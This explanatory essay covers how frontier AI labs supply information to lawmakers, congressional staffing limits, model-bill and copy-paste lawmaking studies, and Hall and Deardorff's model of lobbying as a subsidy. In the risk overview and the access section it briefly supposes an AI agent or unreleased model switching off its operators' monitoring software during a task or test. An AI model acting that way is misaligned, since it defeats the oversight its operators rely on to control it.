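# Information subsidies from frontier AI labs and lawmakers' views of AI risk

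## How legislatures get technical information, and what an information subsidy is

An information subsidy is information that someone with an interest in its use supplies free or cheaply to a person who would otherwise have to spend time or money to get it. In AI policy, the supplier is often a frontier lab, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. The recipient is a legislator or, more often, a legislator's aide. Lab employees know a great deal about their models that outsiders do not, and most legislatures employ few people who could work it out. Political scientists have studied this kind of help in other industries since at least the 1960s. For AI, the question is whether this help changes what lawmakers believe about the technology's risks, or which of those risks they spend their time on.

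Congressional aides often start work on AI policy with little guidance. In *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, a 2026 article in Transformer, which covers AI policy, Samuel Hammond says that people on Capitol Hill usually come to him saying "my boss wants to do something on AI" and have no further direction. Hammond directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Lawmakers are under some pressure to act. By the article's count, legislators in 48 US states had introduced 1,346 AI bills so far that year, and in June two members of Congress had released a draft framework for frontier models that ran to nearly 270 pages.

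An aide in that position can turn to several sources. A company's policy team will give a free briefing. Transformer argued that such briefings fill the gap where Congress lacks technical knowledge, with messages that inevitably suit the company. Hammond's think tank runs an AI policy fellowship for mid-career conservative staff, and Stanford's institute for human-centered AI holds an annual boot camp for congressional staff. The aide can also ask the Congressional Research Service or a technologist working in a nearby office. TechCongress and the Horizon Fellowship both place technologists in government. An aide who goes to a nonprofit may end up hearing from companies too. Hammond's think tank, for example, co-sponsors a network for senior policymakers whose program includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

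### Where a legislator's information comes from

Legislators have never lacked for sources. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, listed executive agencies, constituents, support agencies and outside policy organizations alongside lobbyists. For a member of the US Congress with a technical question, the main ones are these:

- Personal staff work for one member and usually cover several subjects each, while committee staff stick to the committee's own subjects and do much of the drafting.
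- Support agencies serve Congress as a whole: the Congressional Research Service answers members' questions, the Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills would cost, and the Government Accountability Office audits programs and has run a technology assessment team since 2019. (Congress closed its dedicated Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s.)
- Executive agencies, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology with its framework for managing AI risk, send officials to brief members, though those officials work for the president's administration.
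- Hearings put witnesses on the record and under questioning, but the committee picks the witnesses, and members tend to hear what they already want to hear, as the political scientist Lester Milbrath observed in 1963.
- Lobbyists know a few issues in depth and will work on them for a member who shares their aim.
- Nonprofits, which include think tanks, advocacy groups and university centers, publish research, testify and place fellows, and many of them have no campaign money to offer in return for a meeting.
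- Constituents tell a member how a technology is affecting the district, through mail, local meetings and polls, though few of them can explain how it works.

A yes-or-no vote takes only enough information to choose between two options, and colleagues, party whips and the White House all offer cues. Writing a law takes much more, because legislators have to draft definitions, set thresholds and have some idea of how companies will respond. Hall and Deardorff argue that legislators are limited less by missing information than by their capacity to use it. This problem is greater for members of Congress than for most legislators. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that civil servants do more of the policy development in parliamentary systems, whereas Congress has to write the laws itself.

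Lobbyists have some advantages over everyone else on the list. Almost every policy aim has a lobbyist, so a legislator can usually find one who agrees. Lobbyists will take on specific tasks, tailor their arguments to the shared cause, and pass on what they know about where an issue stands in the chamber. The Congressional Research Service cannot argue one side's case because it serves both parties.

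### What makes information a subsidy

Oscar Gandy, the communication scholar who popularized the term "information subsidy", took it from economics. In *Oral History of Oscar H. Gandy, Jr* (Pooley, 2019), he recalls finding the idea in the late 1970s in the work of Randall Bartlett, who wrote about how information subsidies give power over government decisions. The idea was close to Gandy's recent dissertation, which was about the Defense Department's subsidies for educational technology. His book *Beyond Agenda Setting: Information Subsidies and Public Policy* (1982) examined how corporations, bureaucrats, politicians and consumer advocates use the media and other channels to influence policy on science, technology and social services.

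Information takes time and money to find, check and put into usable form, and a busy person uses more of whatever is easiest to get. A source that wants particular facts to circulate can pay to prepare them and hand them over ready to use. The recipient saves time and remains free to ignore the material. The source can gain without lying or bribing anyone, because the facts it paid to prepare will turn up in decisions more often than equally relevant facts that no one paid to prepare. The press release is the standard example. *Evaluating Information Subsidies*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter for communication students, counts news releases and media kits as subsidies because they cost the user less than gathering the same information from scratch.

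Gandy counts consumer advocates among the suppliers of information subsidies, so the term covers a child-safety charity's briefing as much as a lab's. But some suppliers can afford more than others, and in the interview with Pooley, Gandy tied the concept to inequality because powerful actors who pay for subsidies extend the power they already have. Gandy was chiefly interested in government decisions. In *Toward a Political Economy of Framing*, Gandy (2016) noted that later researchers had applied the idea mainly to the media's agenda and the persuasion of individuals, and had done far less on legislatures, regulators and courts.

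Hall, a political scientist, and Deardorff, an economist, reached a similar but broader idea through the study of lobbying. Their legislative subsidy includes policy information, political intelligence and labor. Suppose the aide's boss settles on a bill that would make AI developers report the results of their safety tests. A lab's policy staff can provide policy information by explaining which tests exist and what they measure. They can provide political intelligence by saying which committee members will object and when the chair plans to act. They can also provide labor, which Gandy's term does not obviously cover, by writing the clause on reporting deadlines and a speech to go with it.

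Hall and Deardorff also say that lobbyists give this help selectively, to legislators who already share their objective. It works like a matching grant, growing with the effort the legislator puts in. They quote a 1960 study in which a senator said that lobbyists could explain in half an hour what would otherwise take hours of reading.

### The risks that compete for a lawmaker's time

A legislator who wants to "do something on AI" has to choose which problem to address, and people who work on AI policy disagree about what should come first. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024 and asked what the regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve. The experts named 14 goals. Preventing harm, a goal that covers many different things, came up in 15 of the interviews, and no other goal came up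 in more than seven.

Misuse means deliberate harm by people, such as a criminal gang using a model to find and exploit a flaw in a hospital's network, or a would-be terrorist getting step-by-step help with growing a dangerous virus. Loss of control means harm that no person intended. For example, an AI agent might disable the monitoring software its operators rely on to stop it, because the software was interfering with its task. Job loss needs less explaining, and lawmakers can hear about it from the workers affected, as when claims handlers write to their representative after an insurer replaces them with an AI system.

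Discrimination and surveillance were documented problems before the current models. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed recalled that Facebook had let advertisers target housing ads by race, and that regulators were slow to apply existing rules. Another complained that a heavy focus on text and image generation lets police and surveillance uses go ignored. A police force might, for example, use AI to follow people through a city's street cameras. Harm to children has lately centered on chatbots, and the GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, would require age verification for chatbot users. A copyright complaint might come from a novelist who finds that a developer trained a model on her books without asking or paying. The worry about market concentration is that only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, so they will set prices and terms for everyone who builds on those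 models.

Different committees handle these problems, and different groups approach members about them. A remedy for one problem may do nothing for another, so an age check on chatbots will not stop anyone from attacking a hospital network. Aides' time is also limited, and one who spends a month on copyright has less time for biological weapons.

### Believing in a risk and working on it

A lawmaker's risk view is their belief about how likely and how serious a risk is. Risk priority is the share of the lawmaker's limited time and effort that the risk receives. People often hold a strong view but hardly act on it. Hall and Deardorff describe a first-term philosophical environmentalist with no seat on a relevant committee, who may put almost no effort into environmental law. A senator might likewise think that loss of control could be catastrophic, but sit on a committee that handles children's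 online safety and have staff who spend the whole year on chatbots. Conversely, a member can doubt that AI will cause mass unemployment and still ask for hearings on it because voters keep bringing it up.

Hall and Deardorff think lobbying mostly affects how much priority legislators give an issue, rather than their opinions about it. Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes more sense as a way to help them than to persuade them. If Hall and Deardorff are right, a survey showing that lawmakers' opinions did not change after a company briefing is weak evidence that the briefing failed, because its effect would appear in amendments, speeches and staff hours. A rise in the number of bills about one risk is equally weak evidence that anyone changed their mind about it.

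The line between subsidizing lawmakers' effort and changing their views is blurry. Someone who hears about the same risk every week will probably come to think it more likely. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change preferences, though they consider the right conditions for it uncommon. Agenda-setting, which is influence over the problems and remedies that lawmakers consider, is hard to classify because it directs effort toward a problem immediately and may later change beliefs about it.

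### Influence and capture

Wei and colleagues define "regulatory capture" as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. By this definition, if a lab talks a senator into a reporting rule, the result is not capture if the rule benefits the public. A bad law that Congress writes with no company involved is not capture either, but an ordinary policy failure. Critics of the labs often use the term more loosely, to mean that companies have a lot of influence.

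In the classic account of regulatory capture, which economist George Stigler set out in 1971, established firms seek strict rules to keep competitors out. Most of the experts in the 2024 interviews feared instead that industry would get weak rules or none. Most also did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, although many disliked how much influence it had. The sample was small, and the United States was enforcing no rules for general-purpose AI at the time. But the interviewers excluded anyone then working for a company that develops such models.

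A charge of capture also requires some view of what the public interest is, and people can disagree about that in good faith when there are 14 goals to consider. Influence is easier to establish because it requires only evidence that a company's involvement changed something. An information subsidy is one way to gain influence, and a person can document it in detail without deciding whether the resulting law is bad.

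The information is often good. A former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues a hearing where former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime represented a cryptocurrency exchange. The staffer said they gave "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that fitted the company's goals. According to Hall and Deardorff, outright lies are rare because a group's testimony and press releases make its aims plain to everyone, and a lobbyist known for dishonesty loses access.

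Leaving things out is much safer. A lab's staff can describe its safety testing accurately and at length without mentioning what went into its training data, which several experts in the 2024 interviews said AI companies keep to themselves. The aide gets true and useful material but a lopsided picture. Checking the briefing line by line would not reveal the omission. That takes someone who knows what is missing, and Kosar told Transformer that Congress could use a broker who can "help legislators understand what they’re not being told."

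## Why lawmakers and their staff depend on company expertise

An aide who suspects that a lab left something out of its briefing needs a few free days to investigate. Most congressional offices have so few staff that aides would struggle to find that time.

### Few people and many issues

In 2023 the average House member employed 15 people, about eight of them in Washington, according to *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen 2023), a Congressional Research Service report that counted staff from the House telephone directory. The rest worked in the district, where much of the job is helping residents with problems such as a late veterans' benefit. A member who wanted many more policy staff could not hire them, because the law allows each member only 18 permanent employees, plus up to four part-time or temporary ones.

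Some of the eight manage the member's schedule or deal with the press. First Branch Forecast estimated in *When Interns Become Infrastructure* that legislative staff make up about 21 percent of the House's working capacity, which would come to three or four people in an average office. Interns and other temporary workers make up about 19 percent. The three or four legislative staff divide up every subject that Congress votes on.

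House committee staff also fell by 38 percent, from 1,891 in 1977 to 1,170 in 2023, by Petersen's count, while total House staff rose by about 5 percent. Nearly all of the fall came between 1994 and 1995. Petersen suggests that work may have shifted from lawmaking and oversight in committees to members' individual work, such as constituent service.

Meanwhile, the number of AI bills has grown. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) cites a Brennan Center list of more than 150 AI bills in the 2023–2024 Congress. Transformer counted 1,346 state bills by June 2026, an average of 28 for each of the 48 states. Most bills never become law, but legislators' staff still have to work out what the serious ones would do.

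### Pay and turnover

House aides earn less than people with similar skills could earn at a technology company, although falling pay alone does not explain the gap. The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2001-2025* (2026). The dollar amounts are 2025 pay, and the changes are adjusted for inflation.

| Position | Median pay, 2025 | Change since 2016 | Change since 2001 |
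|---|---|---|---|
| Staff assistant | $60,007 | +34% | +6% |
| Legislative assistant | $77,983 | +18% | +4% |
| Legislative director | $119,400 | +4% | −1% |
| Chief of staff | $185,000 | −7% | −2% |

A legislative assistant usually handles a set of issues, and the legislative director runs the office's policy work. The agency sampled up to 45 offices for each position and left out anyone who had not held the same job all year, so the medians may be a little high.

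Junior staff have gained most from recent pay raises. According to Roll Call's *Some Senate aides make less than a living wage, report finds* (2024), Congress raised House members' office allowances by 21 percent in fiscal 2022, and Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker, set a minimum salary of $45,000. The raises did much less for legislative directors, the staff with enough experience to interest a company's policy team. No House aide can earn more than $228,000 in 2026.

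Many aides leave before they have built up much knowledge. Average tenure on Capitol Hill was 3.1 years in 2019, according to an Alliance for Congress report quoted in HillFaith's *Another Report Finds Hill Aides’ Pay is Uncompetitive, Encourages High Turnover Rates*. That figure predates the pay rise, and tenure may have changed since. If it still held, a typical aide who arrived in 2023 and started learning AI policy then would be leaving about now. Senior staff stay longer. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes 2018) surveyed chiefs of staff and legislative directors in 2016. Those who responded had worked in Congress for about nine years on average, and for their current member for about five.

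Omar Awan told House appropriators in March 2026 that each time a staff member leaves, the office loses expertise and spends time training a replacement (*Testimony of Omar Awan*, 2026). Awan worked in the House's administrative office for more than 22 years and now runs a business that analyzes the House workforce. He added that members set pay office by office, with no shared benchmark for what keeps staff.

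Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues (2018), in *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking*, found that between 1994 and 2013, House members with more experienced legislative staff advanced more bills, and more significant ones. Most of the benefit went to committee chairs and the newest members. A first-term member who takes up AI therefore stands to lose more than most members when an experienced aide leaves.

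### Missing skill and missing access

Even if Congress hired more staff and paid them better, it would still be competing for a small group of people. Many of those who understand AI best already work for Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other large companies, which can offer salaries and stock that Congress could not match, according to Transformer. Samuel Hammond told Transformer that technical talent is especially scarce on the political right. He gave the example of Nvidia, which has plenty of chip experts and makes its money from the chip sales that Congress might restrict.

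Congress could fix this skill shortage by hiring. Suppose a bill covers every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. A legislative assistant without technical training may not know whether the threshold would apply to three companies or three hundred. Someone who has trained large models could give a fair estimate in an afternoon, and it would matter little whether that person worked for a committee, a university or a lab.

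Hiring experts does much less to solve a lack of access. Suppose an unreleased model switched off its monitoring software during a lab's test. Only the lab's employees and any outsiders it had given access would know. Even an excellent engineer on a committee's staff would have to ask the lab. Anyone can buy an Nvidia chip and measure its speed, or put questions to a released model, but outsiders cannot experiment on a model they cannot access. Even after release, they might not see the training data or the records of what went wrong during development.

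Lawmakers need a lab's consent to see its internal evidence, or some way to compel disclosure, such as a subpoena or a law. They also need the skill to interpret the evidence, since test logs mean little to someone who has never run the tests. A skilled aide is also harder to mislead. For example, an aide could notice that a lab reported only the average result of a safety test and ask for the worst result, but could not compel the lab to provide it.

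Labs compete with other sources when they offer general technical expertise. An aide who distrusts a lab's explanation of how safety testing works can call a professor or a nonprofit. But there may be nobody else to ask about the lab's own unreleased model. Rival labs can describe their own models, which gives a rough idea of what is normal, and former employees may know something, but neither can tell the aide what the lab's most recent tests found.

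Dickinson, a law professor, is more pessimistic about what lawmakers can learn. He argues that legislatures "cannot possibly gather the vast, localized, dynamic information" that good technology rules require, least of all for AI, and that regulators with too little expertise turn to the industry for guidance. He concludes that they should mostly leave AI to existing general law, such as the law on fraud and negligence. His argument is strongest for facts that nobody has, such as what models will be able to do in five years, and weaker for facts that a company has already written down and could be made to hand over. General law does not remove the difficulty, because a court hearing a negligence case against a lab will also want to know what the lab's tests showed.

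### Evidence from model bills

Researchers have tested whether legislatures with fewer resources rely more on outside groups, but the main studies predate the current wave of AI bills. They mostly show that limited resources and reliance on outside groups are correlated, not that one causes the other.

*Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) examines the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings companies and mostly conservative state legislators together to write model bills that legislators can introduce in their own states. ALEC also answers research questions and supplies expert witnesses. Legislators paid $50 a year to belong and companies paid $7,000 to $25,000, so companies covered most of the cost of this help. Because ALEC makes no campaign donations, the effect of its expertise is easier to separate from the effect of money.

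A leaked internal ALEC list showed 231 enactments of its model bills in 1995. Hertel-Fernandez compared the totals for 49 states (Kentucky's legislature did not meet) with a survey from the same year that asked state legislators how they divided their time between policy work and other activities such as campaigning and constituent service. His statistical model predicted 14 ALEC laws in a state where legislators spent the least time on policy and about two where they spent the most, while the median state passed three.

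He then looked at 1,236 individual legislators in ten states, using committee leadership posts as a measure of resources because committee chairs usually have more staff. Legislators with no such post drew a predicted 17 percent of the bills they sponsored from ALEC, compared with 7 percent for those with three or more posts. The gap was wider among the most conservative legislators, at 35 percent compared with 10 percent. He found no clear difference among the most liberal.

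This fits Hall and Deardorff's idea that lobbyists help people who already agree with them. A conservative legislator with no staff already wanted pro-business laws, and ALEC made them less work to produce. Gene Whisnant, a state representative in Oregon, called ALEC a great resource for a part-time legislator. His staff consisted of his wife, working half-time, and an aide who came in three days a week between sessions.

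The help also went to legislators who were not allies. About 36 percent of the non-Republicans in the sample sponsored at least one ALEC bill. Patrick Hope, who co-chaired the Virginia legislature's progressive caucus, said some of his colleagues had introduced ALEC bills after hearing only that they were good for business. "We don't know what we don't know," he said of his fellow legislators. In such cases, a lack of staff seems to have affected both what legislators believed about a bill and how much work they could put into it.

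Hertel-Fernandez sets out most of the study's limits. He had one year of data on one organization, and the list came from ALEC itself, although he matched nearly all of its claims in ten states to real laws. Committee chairs differ from junior members in experience as well as staffing, and may have their own bills to push. No group on the left worked in the same way at a similar scale, so the study cannot show whether thin staffing favors business in particular or anyone who offers a finished bill.

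Some political scientists expect the opposite pattern. Lynda Powell, whose work Hertel-Fernandez discusses, argues that interest groups have more influence in full-time, well-funded legislatures, because a seat there is worth more and campaigns cost more. Both views could be right, since a legislature that hires more staff might rely less on lobbyists' drafts while its members rely more on donors.

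### Evidence from copied text

Jansa, Hansen and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, measured reliance on outside text directly. They collected nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread between states from 1982 to 2014, and compared each new law with the most similar one that another state had already passed. They turned each text into a list of word counts and calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists:

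similarity = Σ(AᵢBᵢ) / (√ΣAᵢ² × √ΣBᵢ²)

Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the number of times word *i* appears in each bill. The score is 1 if the bills use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. After the researchers multiplied the scores by 100, Indiana's 2000 law on parents who give up a newborn at a safe place had a fairly high score of 71.2 against the 1999 Texas law. Two bills on one subject will always share some vocabulary, so the scores are more useful for comparing states than for measuring how much anyone copied.

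Legislatures with longer sessions, more staff and higher salaries copied less. The predicted score was 20.7 points lower for California, at the top of the researchers' main index, than for New Hampshire, at the bottom. Staff spending seemed to be the main reason, but the researchers call the evidence on staffing inconclusive. Each extra $100,000 of staff spending per legislator went with a score 3.9 points lower, after they allowed for session length and salaries. However, their data did not meet an assumption behind that calculation, and the staffing result was not statistically significant when they used a method that does not need the assumption.

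Copying from another state may be an alternative to copying from a lobbyist, because a legislator who can borrow California's text has less need of a company's. But the borrowed text may itself have come from an interest group, and such groups had written model bills for six of the 12 policies. An earlier comparison on the London School of Economics blog (2015) found that, on two issues, state legislators drew on interest groups' model bills more than on other states' laws. Copying can also carry over errors. Missouri's governor once vetoed a bill because it cited the wrong federal statute, which legislators had copied from an ALEC model. For AI, the risk is that several legislatures could adopt a definition that suits one lab, without anyone checking it again.

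### What congressional staff get wrong

In August 2016, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked chiefs of staff and legislative directors in Congress to guess what share of people in their district or state supported each of five policies. They got 101 responses from 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6 percent, and Democratic offices were somewhat overrepresented. The guesses were often far from estimates based on large opinion surveys, even though staff might be expected to know their constituents' opinions well. For example, 91 percent of the staff underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78 percent underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions.

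Longer-serving staff did no better, which suggests that cutting turnover would not fix this problem. Staff who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and liberal membership groups made larger errors. But nearly all the business groups in the survey were conservative, so the researchers could not separate the effect of hearing from business from the effect of hearing from conservatives.

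Two experiments in the survey came closer to testing cause and effect. In the first, the researchers asked staff how many statements on a list they agreed with, but not which ones. Half the staff saw an extra statement, which said that talking to a group that had donated to their member had given them a new perspective on a policy. The difference between the average counts in the two groups implies that about 45 percent agreed with the extra statement. With so few respondents, the true share could be anywhere from almost none to almost all, and staff who gained a new perspective did not necessarily change their minds.

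In the second experiment, staff imagined getting letters about a bill. Of those told the letters came from employees of a large local company, 62 percent thought the letters were at least somewhat representative of constituents' opinions. The figure was 34 percent for letters from ordinary constituents and 29 percent for letters from members of a nonprofit. Each group had only 17 to 36 people, and the researchers had not registered their hypotheses in advance, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

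The survey did not ask about AI or technical facts. If staff make the same kind of mistake about AI, a company could change how much priority a member gives a risk by giving the office a wrong idea of how much voters care about it, even without saying anything about the technology.

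## The model of lobbying as a subsidy

Lobbyists spend most of their time with allies, which seems an odd way to influence anyone. Raymond Bauer, Ithiel de Sola Pool and Lewis Dexter noticed this in a 1963 study of American trade policy. They described lobbyists as "service bureaus" for friendly members of Congress, and concluded that people overrated lobbyists' power to persuade. If they were right, it is hard to see why companies kept paying for lobbying. Hall and Deardorff agreed that lobbyists serve their allies but rejected the conclusion, arguing that this service is how lobbyists influence policy.

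### Why vote-buying and persuasion explain it poorly

Many political scientists and economists have treated lobbying as a trade, usually of campaign contributions for votes. No court would enforce such a deal, so either side could break it after getting what it wanted. Groups also give most of their money to legislators who would have supported them anyway, and the amounts are small. Hall and Deardorff put the median contribution from a political action committee, the usual channel for a group's campaign money, at well under $1,000. They cite a careful study by Thomas Stratmann in which farm groups seemed to win votes on the 1985 farm bill for about $180 per vote in extra contributions, and remark that legislators were practically giving their votes away at that price. The trade model also cannot explain why congressional offices seek out think tanks and charities that have no campaign money.

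Other researchers have treated lobbying as persuasion. In their account, the lobbyist knows something the legislator does not, such as how a policy would work or what voters think of it, and reveals it to change the legislator's mind. The best target would then be an undecided legislator. David Austen-Smith and John Wright suggested in 1994 that lobbyists visit their allies to counteract the other side's lobbying. But by their reasoning, lobbyists would visit only those allies who might waver, and would spend more time on undecided members than on either side's supporters. Most studies have found that lobbyists concentrate on allies and seldom approach the undecided. Persuasion also does not explain why lobbyists produce so many long reports and detailed analyses, when a legislator deciding how to vote needs much less.

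### Five assumptions and a budget line

Hall and Deardorff make five assumptions about legislators and lobbyists:

1. Legislators have to work to influence policy. Voting is easy, but drafting an amendment or negotiating with colleagues takes effort.
2. Time, staff and information are scarce, even for committee chairs, who have more of them.
3. Every legislator cares about several policies at once.
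4. Legislators care about some issues more than others, because of their own convictions or their constituents' interests.
5. Lobbyists specialize in a few issues, so they have more time and expertise to put into each one than a legislator does.

In the earlier example, a member has a bill that would make AI developers report safety test results. A graph can show progress on that bill (issue A) on the horizontal axis and progress on everything else the member works on (O) on the vertical axis. The member's limited effort then appears as a downward-sloping budget line, because more work on the bill means less work on something else. Progress can include delaying a bill the member dislikes.

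Indifference curves represent the member's preferences, and each curve joins combinations of progress that the member considers equally good. The member does best where the budget line just touches the highest curve it can reach. In Hall and Deardorff's model, the lobbyist moves the budget line but not the curves, so the member can make more progress toward the same goals. A lobbyist who bought the member's support or changed the member's mind would change the curves instead.

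The lobbyist can move the line with a simple grant or a matching grant. A simple grant is a fixed amount of help, such as the text of a speech the member had already decided to give. It shifts the whole line outward, because the member can spend the time saved on anything. A matching grant grows with the member's own work on A, so the same work produces more progress on A and the line swings outward along the A axis.

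Hall and Deardorff liken most lobbying to a matching grant because the legislator has to contribute effort too. A lobbyist can suggest an amendment but cannot introduce it or call in favors from other legislators. The legislator may also have to take an aide off another task to work out the details with the lobbyist, and that task then gets less attention.

### A worked example

Suppose the member's office has 100 staff hours to spend and the member values their use according to this formula:

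U = 0.2 ln A + 0.8 ln O

A and O are the hours of work that go into the reporting bill and into everything else, whoever does the work, and 0.2 is the weight the member gives to issue A. Hall and Deardorff use a more general function, but this one keeps the arithmetic simple. With a formula of this kind, the best split of hours is proportional to the weights, so the member spends 20 hours on the reporting bill and 80 on everything else.

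Now a lab's policy team does 20 hours of work on the bill for free. There are 120 hours of work to divide, and the member still wants a 20/80 percent split, which comes to 24 hours on the bill and 96 on other issues. The office gets there by cutting its own work on the bill from 20 hours to four. The lab has supplied 20 hours, but the bill has gained only four. (If the lab gave more than 25 hours, the office would have no hours of its own left to withdraw, and every further hour would go to the bill.)

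A one-for-one match works much better for the lab. The lab now adds an hour for each hour the office spends on the bill. The office still spends 20 of its own hours on the bill and 80 on other issues, so the lab adds 20 and the bill gets 40. The lab gives the same 20 hours as before, but the bill gains five times as many hours.

The result also depends on how willing the member is to give up progress on one issue for progress on another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the formula above. This formula has an elasticity of 2:

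U = (√(0.2A) + √(0.8O))²

Without help, the member still splits the hours 20/80. With the one-for-one match, the member puts twice as many of the office's own hours into other issues as into the bill, or 66.7 hours against 33.3. The lab's matching hours bring the bill's total to 66.7. Other issues get 13.3 fewer hours than they would without the match, even though the office has more help. If the elasticity were below 1, a match would free up some time for other issues.

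A stronger ally, who gives A a weight of 0.6 in the first formula, starts with 60 hours on the bill and 40 on other issues.

| Member's weight on A | Help | Hours on A | Hours on other issues | Lobbyist's hours | Gain on A per lobbyist hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | None | 20 | 80 | 0 | – |
| 0.2 | Simple grant | 24 | 96 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | One-for-one match | 40 | 80 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 0.2, elasticity 2 | One-for-one match | 66.7 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 1.4 |
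| 0.6 | None | 60 | 40 | 0 | – |
| 0.6 | Simple grant | 72 | 48 | 20 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | One-for-one match | 120 | 40 | 60 | 1.0 |

With a simple grant, each hour of help gains three times as much from the strong ally as from the weak one. This is the reasoning behind Hall and Deardorff's claim that lobbyists should help most the members who already work hardest on their issue. It holds less well for matching grants, which they consider more realistic. When the office's hours are equally productive on every issue, their appendix implies that an hour given through a small match adds this much to A:

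gain per hour = s + σ(1 − s)

Here s is the share of time the member gave A before any help, and σ is the elasticity. If σ is 1, the gain is one hour for any ally. If σ is 2, the gain is 1.8 hours for the member with a weight of 0.2 and 1.4 hours for the member with a weight of 0.6. A lobbyist with few hours to spare would then do better with the weaker ally, though the stronger ally can still absorb far more help in total. Hall and Deardorff suspect that only lobbyists who have worked closely with a member for a long time could judge that member's elasticity.

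### What Hall and Deardorff predict

Hall and Deardorff draw 11 hypotheses from the model. They expect lobbyists to lobby mostly their allies, and their strongest allies most of all. Lobbyists will leave opponents alone, because briefing an office cannot reduce its staff hours, and will seldom approach uncommitted members, who might waste the help. As lobbying increases, allies will work more on the issue, and the strongest allies will increase their work the most. Other members will not become more active when lobbied.

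Two of Hall and Deardorff's hypotheses concern public interest groups. They expect legislators to meet with groups that share their aims, even those with no campaign money and few members, and to do more work on those groups' issues as a result, because the groups can offer research, political intelligence and labor. If lobbying were a trade, such groups would struggle to get a meeting. They may even have an advantage, since they tend to have a reputation for accuracy and the press treats their reports more favorably than a company's.

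Lobbyists will also favor allies who get more done with each hour. A committee chair has experienced staff and some control over the agenda, and a majority party leader can speed up or kill a bill with relatively little effort. If two members care equally about reporting rules, a lab would do better to help the one who chairs the committee that handles those rules.

The hypotheses leave out some familiar kinds of lobbying, including last-minute efforts to win undecided votes. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try to change a member's position when the member has a weak preference, a public vote is likely, and the result is in doubt. They think this is uncommon because so much legislative work happens in committee or behind the scenes. Even then, lobbyists may give an ally a list of wavering colleagues and let the ally persuade them.

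Public campaigns can change a member's preferences too. In one of Hall and Deardorff's examples, a health charity teaches parents that air pollution harms children with asthma. A member who already favors cleaner air works harder for it, since more voters will notice. A strong opponent keeps the same position but becomes less active, and a member near the middle may switch sides.

If the theory is right, lobbying can skew a legislature's work without corrupting anyone in it. Members pursue aims they sincerely hold, with help they welcome. But the help comes mostly from groups that can afford to give it, so other constituents' concerns get less attention. Members may never learn which concerns these are, because nobody records what an aide would have worked on if the lobbyist had not called. A simple grant would skew the work less, since members could spend most of the time it saves on other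 issues.

### A test on clean air rules

The closest test of these predictions comes from the fight over the Environmental Protection Agency's proposal in late 1996 to set stricter limits on smog and soot. In *What Happens After the Alarm?*, Hall and Miler (2008) examined how lobbying affected the 51 members of the House Commerce Committee, which oversaw the agency's clean air rules. They interviewed nine of the 14 main lobbyists against the rule and six of the eight for it. Each lobbyist went through a list of committee members and estimated how often they had been in contact with each office.

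Hall and Miler measured effort by counting the substantive points each member made for or against the rule in letters to the agency and at five hearings. They also needed to know who the allies were before the lobbying started, since lobbying might have changed members' positions. The health and environmental coalition gave them its private ratings of committee members, which it had drawn up more than a month earlier.

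Both sides concentrated on their allies. Industry lobbyists had more than three times as many contacts with allies as with uncommitted members, and almost six times as many as with opponents. For the health and environmental groups, the ratios were more than two to one and more than four to one.

Allies who heard from lobbyists more often also did more. Hall and Miler estimate that a typical environmental ally would make about one point in favor of the rule with no contacts and almost four after 30. An industry ally would go from 2.5 points against the rule to about four. After 80 contacts, an industry ally would make about ten more points than with none. Going from no contacts to 20 had three times as much effect on a subcommittee chair as on an ordinary subcommittee member, consistent with the prediction about productive allies.

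Contacts with uncommitted members and opponents had no detectable effect. Neither did campaign contributions, although more than half the committee had received at least $30,000 from industry groups in the previous election cycle. The health and environmental groups had given almost nothing and still got more work from their allies. But industry had about twice as many contacts with the committee and, according to reports at the time, spent more than $40 million on the issue.

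In the interviews, lobbyists described drafting hearing questions and making research easier to understand. One said his coalition got "panic calls" just before hearings from aides who needed questions for their members, and several said that high staff turnover made offices rely on them more. These accounts are consistent with lobbyists helping legislators with their workload. However, lobbyists on both sides said they had tried to persuade weakly committed members to sign letters.

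The main doubt is whether the lobbying caused the extra work, since lobbyists may have called the allies they expected to be busiest. Hall and Miler checked for this with two statistical tests and found no sign of it, but such tests are weak with a sample of only 51 members. They studied one case, with unusually active groups on both sides, and call their analysis exploratory. They also cannot tell whether allies came to care more about air pollution after dozens of conversations about it, because they measured members' positions only before the lobbying. The lobbying did not stop the rule, which President Clinton approved in June 1997.

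Some evidence fits the theory less well. For example, some non-Republican state legislators sponsored ALEC model bills. A ready-made bill may take so little work to use that it appeals even to legislators with little interest in the cause.

### Subsidies when both sides are short of resources

Hall and Deardorff treat policy information as something that saves a legislator work, but it can also change what the legislator believes. *Strategic Legislative Subsidies* (Ellis and Groll, 2018) models a lobby that can offer both evidence and help with passing a law, where the lobby and the policymaker may each run short of resources. Ellis and Groll cite the drug company Merck's campaign for a vaccine against the virus that causes cervical cancer. Merck gave policymakers information about the vaccine, drafted legislation and mobilized female legislators. Within a year, 24 states had proposed bills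 to make the vaccine mandatory for teenage girls, and policymakers admitted that they had relied mostly on Merck's work.

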